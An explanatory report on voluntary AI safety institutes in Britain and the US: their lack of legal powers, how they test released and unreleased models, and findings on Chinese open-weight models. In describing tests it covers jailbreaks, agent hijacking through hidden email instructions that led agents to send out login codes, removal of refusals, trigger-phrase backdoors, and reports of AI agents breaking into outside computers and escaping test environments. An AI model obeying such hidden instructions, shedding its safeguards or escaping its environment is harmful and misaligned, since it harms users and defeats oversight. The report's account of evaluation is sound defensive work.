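# Testing AI systems without legal powers: what voluntary AI safety institutes can and cannot do

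## What AI safety institutes are, and the powers a testing body can have

An AI safety institute is a government office whose technical staff study and test the most capable AI systems. Private companies build and own nearly all of these systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore, Australia and others followed. In most of these countries, no law obliges a company to let the institute test its systems, which is unusual for a public body that deals with danger.

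An institute without legal powers can test a system that is already public, since its staff can use it much as any customer can. It needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased system. It cannot order the developer to do anything, so whatever the testers find, the developer decides whether to fix the fault, delay the release or go ahead.

### How the institutes began

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) trace the safety institute model to April 2023, when the UK government announced a taskforce of experts to work on the most advanced AI models. That November, on the second day of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to test new models before and after release,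 so that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety.

The summit also produced a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten national governments, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the UK government, the governments agreed that they have "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs". This wording does not give governments a right to carry out the tests or require any company to hand over a model.

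In the same week, the Biden administration announced an American counterpart. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, to evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for testing them (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). Japan set up its own institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. All three are government bodies that rely on technical staff, work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers.

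Singapore and Canada created outwardly similar bodies, while France's evaluation centre puts more emphasis on innovation. The European Union's AI Office, unlike them, regulates as well as evaluates. Australia, which announced its institute in November 2025, copied the voluntary British model, as ITPro noted in *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. National institutes also run joint tests through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

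In 2025 both of the founding institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" that earlier officials had justified on national security grounds.

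The American body has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and by October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks have changed much less than its name. The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats most of the 2025 task list word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". For simplicity, this report refers to the UK institute and the US centre, whatever the year.

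### What the testers handle

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition roughly follows the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, and a model that qualified last year may not qualify today. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the current best, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. One way to identify them early is by the amount of computing used to train them, though the institute acknowledges that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

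An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, and the developer can monitor the traffic, filter it or close the customer's account.

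Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Testers examine safeguards, but safeguards can also prevent them from finding out what a model knows. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the refusal alone does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer. The difference matters because users find ways around safeguards, and a thief with the model's weights could train them away. Developers therefore often give the US centre, CAISI, versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to its announcement of its May 2026 testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

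Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. The tests range from automated question sets to weeks of work by specialists. Timing matters because a developer can still fix an unreleased model before anyone outside has used it, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them.

The AI Security Institute tests AI systems but does not certify or approve them. It considers the science too young for an evaluator to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), had already ruled out designating any system as "safe". A developer therefore could not truthfully advertise a model as "approved by the UK institute".

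### Institutes, standards bodies and regulators

People often confuse these bodies, and the American arrangement does not help, since it houses an institute inside a standards body.

A standards body writes down agreed ways of making or measuring things. NIST, for example, keeps America's official time with atomic clocks and has set standards for data encryption (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). Companies mostly follow such standards because a common measure is useful to them or because a customer insists. A regulator enforces legally binding rules and can act against a company that breaks them.

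An institute mainly measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and passes the results to governments and developers. The British institute's founding paper describes it as "not a regulator", gives it no responsibility for release decisions, and makes its exchange of information with companies voluntary.

In practice the work can overlap. The US centre helps industry write voluntary standards. A test that an institute invents may end up in a standard, which a legislature may later make compulsory. Only the legislation would then bind the developer, who could otherwise ignore even a good test.

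### Five powers

A public body that oversees a product may hold any of five powers, and it can hold one without the others. Judging what an institute lacks therefore means looking at each power separately.

1. The power to demand information obliges a company to hand over documents and answer questions. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can serve a company with a notice that compels it to reply.
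2. The power to demand access obliges the company to produce the thing itself, here the model, so that outsiders can test it. An inspector from Britain's Health and Safety Executive can enter a factory and take away samples.
3. The power to require a test before release keeps a product off the market until someone has done the testing. The US Food and Drug Administration does not let a company sell a new drug until it has seen the results of clinical trials.
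4. The power to order changes or stop a release overrides the company's own decision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall a defective model.
5. The power to penalise makes disobedience expensive. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fines banks that break its rules.

I use "access power" to mean the power to demand information and the model itself, and "stop power" to mean the power to delay, restrict or end a model's release or use. Most of the argument about AI institutes concerns these two powers, which serve quite different purposes.

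A body that can only demand documents learns what the developer's own staff found, and has to trust that they looked hard. The British institute's founding paper complained in 2023 that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. Access to the model lets a body run its own tests, but doesn't let it act on the results. Testers who discover that a model gives real help with a cyberattack can tell the developer, ministers and perhaps the public, but can do nothing more. A compulsory test has the same weakness if nothing follows from failing it. Penalties give force to the other powers, because without them a company can refuse a demand without consequence.

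The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), contrasts the US centre with the highway safety agency, which runs cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The crash tests need little legal power, because the agency buys the cars from dealers, as anyone could. But unlike an AI institute, the agency has the power to act when a car turns out to be dangerous.

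An AI model can do damage before its release, which makes the comparison with drugs and cars misleading in one respect. A new drug in a warehouse harms nobody, so a rule that applies at the moment of sale covers most of the danger. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations, and some of these agents had escaped from test environments. A power to require tests before release would not have prevented those incidents.

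In November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for legislation on AI safety and security. The committee wants safeguards to apply while developers are still building and testing their systems, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The ten weaknesses it lists in British protection include the lack of any statutory power to access models, mandatory safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use, or powers to halt unsafe development or deployment.

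### Why a mandate brings no power

The institutes do have official backing, in the form of a mandate, meaning a task and a budget. The UK institute's annual budget is about £66 million, against $10 million for the US centre, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. This money pays for scientists and computing time, but it does not change any developer's legal position.

A minister can hire experts and give them a job by executive decision, because that concerns only the government's own staff and money, but the government needs a law to compel a private company. The UK institute began with a policy paper, and no Act of Parliament gives it authority over developers. It started in the science ministry and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, according to the AI Security Institute page on the government's website. The US centre also began with an executive decision. It still had no permanent legal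 standing in May 2026, and the bills to establish it in law had not passed, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

A statute that creates an AI safety institute might not give it any power over developers. The law can establish the institute, require it to evaluate advanced models, and provide for a director and an annual grant, but those clauses impose duties only on the government. Unless another clause puts a duty on developers and attaches a consequence to breaking it, a developer can refuse the statutory institute just as it could refuse the old one. NIST is a precedent. Congress founded it in 1901 and its legal standing is not in doubt, but the standards it helps industry write are still voluntary.

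A statute would make an institute's position more secure. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the first institutes benefited from having no regulatory powers because they avoided the bureaucracy and political fights that come with them. That was a reasonable reading in October 2024, but it looks weaker now, at least for the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April 2026 the White House removed the US centre's new director after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre was drawn into politics even though it had no regulatory powers, and without a statute it had little protection.

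A government can have power over AI even when its institute has none. According to the same article, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The centre is part of that department and had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the centre was peripheral to the decision and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. The department therefore had a kind of power to stop a model, under a law that Congress did not write for AI safety, but the people who understood the model best did not hold that power. Powers are similarly split in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office can pursue an AI developer over personal data but not over whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

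In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before release if necessary. In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and set out plans for stronger protection. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers in the plans, ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

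## Testing models that are already released, which needs no permission

An institute can test a public model by paying for access through the developer's API. If the developer has published the weights, the institute can instead download them and run the model on its own computers, where the developer has no control over the testing.

### Buying access

To test a model through an API, a tester opens an account and receives a key, a long password that identifies the account and lets the developer bill it. The tester's program then sends the model a set of questions, stores the answers and marks them. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, rather than just describe one, the tester also needs a program called a scaffold, which runs the model's commands on a sealed-off computer and returns the output so that the model can try again. The UK institute publishes free software for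 this, called Inspect, and the US centre uses it too, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

The same account is enough for a basic test of safeguards. The tester sends harmful requests in plain words, then sends them again inside a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), and counts how often the model complies.

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which is most of what a safeguard test involves. The developer's monitoring may not distinguish testers from attackers, and the developer can close the accounts of both. An institute could ask for an exemption, but its testing would then depend on the developer's permission. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send in a given time, can also stretch a large test over days.

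Filters can also hide a model's capabilities, and an ordinary customer cannot switch them off. CAISI calls these filters system-level safeguards, to distinguish them from the model-level safeguards that the developer trains into the model.

The developer can also change the product without telling anyone. It can release a new version under the old name or tighten a filter, and a customer who sees only the answers cannot reliably tell. A result from March may not describe the product on sale in June, and a second laboratory that gets a different score cannot tell whether the first one made a mistake or the product changed.

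Some of the most capable models are not on general sale. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. An institute cannot simply buy access to such a model. The more dangerous a closed model is, the more likely its developer is to restrict it, so testing without permission tends to fail where outside testing matters most.

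### Running the weights

The US centre, for example, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and loaded them onto the centre's own cloud servers. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. Before relying on any result, they repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching scores, which suggested they had set the model up correctly.

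Nobody can ban a tester who runs the model on their own hardware, and only that hardware limits the number of questions they can ask. The model file stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat the work years later. The test questions also stay private, whereas testing through an API reveals them to whoever runs the service.

The weights also let testers change the model. They can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests, as a criminal with the same weights could. They can also use abliteration, which suppresses the pattern inside the model associated with refusal. But CAISI did neither to GLM-5.2 and tested only what a user could get from it through prompts. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

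Running a large model takes expensive chips and people who know how to use them. Testers who run the bare weights also learn little about the developer's own app, which may have extra filters, and CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results. Even with the weights, testers can't discover everything a model might do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A model could, for example, write sound code in every test and insecure code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

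The American half of the GLM-5.2 comparison did depend on the developers, because CAISI measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. An institute without the developers' cooperation could still have tested GLM-5.2, but it would have had a much poorer basis for comparison.

### What the US centre found in Chinese models

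President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025 the centre published the first large evaluation, which covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

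The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on the American models. In one such test, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

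Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced these findings as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to examine closely how CAISI chooses its tests. In the spring of 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about level with American models released two months before it, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, released about eight months before it. CAISI's evaluation is fairly sound, because it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

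Two of those benchmarks were also held out, meaning that their questions were not public. Questions that circulate online can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without any gain in ability. V4 scored 74% against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private software test that the centre built. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI also gave keeping questions out of training data as the reason for withholding those of DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that his company developed with the centre.

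To turn many scores into a lag in months, the centre borrows a method from the marking of exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by roughly ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The lag is the time between V4's release and that of the earlier American model with about the same ability. It depends partly on commercial timing, since the measured lag is three months shorter if the American company holds back its finished model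 for three months.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. The centre found that it performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its safeguards depended heavily on how a request was framed. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even inside a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software without mentioning malicious intent.

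Its successor, GLM-5.3, followed in August. The US centre judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that result, but the security firm Irregular also reported from its own tests that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

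Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the US centre were biasing its estimate to favour American companies, one would expect it to be the longer of the two.

These findings go out of date quickly. In 2025 the centre reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

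### The UK institute's estimate of the lag

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The institute's internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

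The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They ranged from tasks for a technically minded novice to tasks for someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

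The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before it and was not among the best cyber models even then. "Four to seven months" therefore understates how far behind V4-Pro was on this longer attack.

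UK AISI treats the range results as the weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The ranges also have no defenders watching the network, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. But the institute did not optimize its set-up for the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

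Price may matter to an attacker as much as skill. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The institute sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Those who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can get similar abilities without the safeguards. Testing without permission works well for this purpose because the warning is useful even if the developer ignores it. The institute cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would soon repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic's results for the open model GLM-5.3, two months later, suggest that it had very nearly done so.

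### A joint exercise of the international network

Open-weight models also suit joint work between countries, since every participant can run the same model without the developer's permission. In early 2025, members of the international network tested how well the safeguards of two open-weight models held up in ten languages, including Mandarin, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part.

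The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model marked the answers, and human reviewers then checked its marking. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a good result in English did not guarantee a good result in another language. The human reviewers also disagreed with the automated marker more in some languages than in others, which is a problem for any institute that relies on automated marking to save time.

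Few institutes have staff who can judge answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili, so it would have been hard for any one of them to do this alone. But the exercise was mainly about how to test, and it did not produce a rating buyers could use or a finding that either developer had to respond to.

### The comparison with crash tests

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, as evidence that a tester can change an industry without regulating it. Several governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups back the programme, which published its first results in 1997. It buys cars from dealers or picks them from normal production, so that makers cannot send in specially strengthened ones. It crashes the cars, scores them on the damage to the dummies and on other safety features, and publishes a rating of up to five stars. Makers may pay for a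 test, but they do not choose the result.

Euro NCAP's influence comes from buyers, since it cannot take a car off the road. The Rover 100 got one star for protecting its occupants in the first round of tests, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within a year. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars. A Volvo earned four a few months later, and carmakers now advertise five-star ratings.

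An institute that tests open-weight models gets them in much the same way, and publishing comparable scores could put some pressure on developers. Businesses do not want an agent that forwards their login codes to a stranger, so a public score for how easily an agent can be hijacked might work like a star rating.

The comparison does not hold for misuse. A five-star car protects the people inside it, including the driver who bought it. When a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers, and the customer who wanted the attack prefers weak safeguards. Even honest buyers may care more about price and performance than safety. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers kept buying it for years because it was cheap and it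 worked. The Homeland Security Committee now sees cost and near-frontier performance driving the adoption of Chinese models in the same way.

Euro NCAP also supplements legal safety standards, which a car must meet before anyone can sell it in Europe. Authorities can order recalls too, so Euro NCAP only has to persuade carmakers to do better than the minimum. Most countries set no such minimum for AI models. Crash tests also measure something that engineers understand well. Carmakers know the tests in advance and design for them, but this does little harm because a car that protects a dummy in a realistic crash will usually protect a person too. An AI model that has seen the test questions, however, may score well only because it has learned the answers.

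### Results that come after the release

The main weakness of testing public models is that the results usually arrive late. This is often tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can still tighten a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can no longer take any of these steps, and UK AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

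The US centre has become much faster, but mostly it still publishes after the weights are out.

| Model | Weights public | US centre's result published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, with the UK institute |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

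A developer can choose to leave time for testing before it publishes a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later, which gave outsiders a similar chance to test the model before then.

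The British and American institutes used that gap to test Kimi K3 jointly, outside the international network. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. On 41 flaws in browser software, it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

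The institutes published these findings four days before the weights were due. They had no power to delay the release, and Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

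## How voluntary agreements give institutes access to unreleased models

An institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only under an agreement with its developer. Outsiders know only some of the terms of the British and American agreements, mostly from official announcements, an executive order and press reports.

### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US centre in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. They agreed to share models before and after release. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full text of the agreements was not public. The press release mentioned no penalty for ignoring a test result and did not define which results would require action.

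The centre has since renegotiated both agreements. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson called them "ongoing" and said they reflected "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what two parties intend to do for each other, usually without legally binding either. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes the agreements as voluntary commitments and not contracts.

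On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations were of unreleased models. The agreements also cover tests after release, and one model may account for several evaluations, so the centre may have tested far fewer than 40 models before release.

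NIST said that the renegotiated terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. Because a memorandum is easy to revise, the centre could shift its testing towards national security without waiting for Congress, and a later administration could abandon the testing just as easily.

The centre also uses research agreements, which do not have to involve an unreleased model. The agreement it announced with Scale AI in February 2025 led to the DualChem test, which Scale ran on roughly 30 frontier models, as FedScoop reported.

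### Confidentiality

A developer that shares an unreleased model risks having it leaked to competitors or stolen by a foreign government. The fullest public list of protections is in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up a separate testing scheme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with permission to handle the model steals or leaks it.

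The limits on use may be the hardest to agree on. The scheme includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws could help with both jobs. The Next Web reported in May that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos. A developer that hands over a model for testing may not want the testers to keep using it for espionage.

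Confidentiality also means the public may never hear about a fault. Haven noted that the 2024 agreements did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose safety problems, although both had chosen to publish some information about their safety work.

### Delivering the model

A developer can give testers a private API account, which keeps the model on the developer's servers, or it can put a copy of the weights on government-controlled computers. The private account is simpler and exposes the weights to fewer people. But it can reveal the test questions to the developer, and a question about nuclear or biological weapons can itself be secret. NIST says the agreements support testing in classified environments. This suggests that some models run on secure systems cut off from the developer's ordinary servers, but NIST has not described the arrangement.

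Few of the government's weapons specialists work at the centre, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests and give regular feedback through the taskforce.

According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes do not. A developer can easily switch off its filters. Refusals are harder to remove because training has built them into the weights, so the developer may supply a copy that never went through that part of the training. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how easily its safeguards fail.

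Testers may also receive a model that differs slightly from the public version, because developers often keep adjusting it until shortly before launch. An early copy leaves time to fix problems, whereas a copy closer to the final version usually arrives after the company has set a launch date. Haven suggested that companies submit models at consistent points in their development cycles, and that the centre tell them how long its tests take. She also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in April 2024 called testing before deployment "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

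### The testing window and the June 2026 order

NIST's announcement gives no length for the centre's testing window. The June order does set one for its own scheme, which covers only cyber capabilities and works as follows:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
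2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

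The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered only two would still comply with the order. A developer that never asks about its model is not part of the scheme.

The length of the window was negotiated. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for automated question sets and repeated attempts on a simulated network, but a study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory can take months.

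Under the order, the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security design the scheme and consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. That part of the order does not mention the US centre, although the centre had more experience of testing unreleased models than most of these bodies.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. A later government could make these compulsory more easily than it could create them from scratch. However, the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

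Developers gave the government early access before the scheme was complete. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both events came after the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June.

### A framework that nobody outside has read

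The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August an official said they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the official gave no details of the measures the government would use or how it would report the results. The White House then discussed the framework with developers in private. It had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

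The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them would spoil the test and show attackers which weaknesses worry it most. But it could publish the rest of the framework, including the length of the tests, the protections for developers and the procedure after a bad result, without revealing any questions. Without seeing those terms, a smaller company that was not at the meetings cannot easily decide whether to take part, and Congress cannot judge whether the scheme works.

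### The report and the exit

The testers send their findings to the developer. NIST says the centre's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without seeing the evidence.

Haven described a choice in how much the developer and the testers talk. If the developer only submits a model and waits for a report, testing hardly disrupts its work, but the testers may misread a result that an engineer could have explained. Regular discussion makes the tests more thorough but takes more of everyone's time. It also gives the developer more chances to talk the testers out of a finding, which matters when the final report is confidential. The published terms don't oblige a developer to reply to the report, fix a fault or postpone a launch.

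The developer can leave the agreement at any time, according to The Next Web. The public does not know whether the developer must give notice, or what happens to the centre's test records and any copies of the model when it leaves. A dissatisfied developer could also limit testing without leaving, by sending its next model too late for serious testing or sending only the version with full safeguards.

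The government's side of the arrangement can weaken too. Chris Fall, the centre's director when it announced the May agreements, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent head. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two unnamed former officials said that the White House had recently become informally involved in supervising the centre's officials. Some critics feared that this would let the White House soften findings in deference to the industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. A developer that agreed to share its secrets with a technical office may view the agreement differently if the White House supervises that office.

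### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, earlier called xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fills one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of checks that each company accepted:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or getting into systems without permission
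- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The accord covers training as well as use, so it also applies before a model's release. But none of the four layers gives a government institute a model to test. Each company hires its own auditor, who has a commercial reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditors have the same problem, but the law gives them duties and makes them liable for bad work, while the accord has no such legal backing.

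Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accepted only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles.

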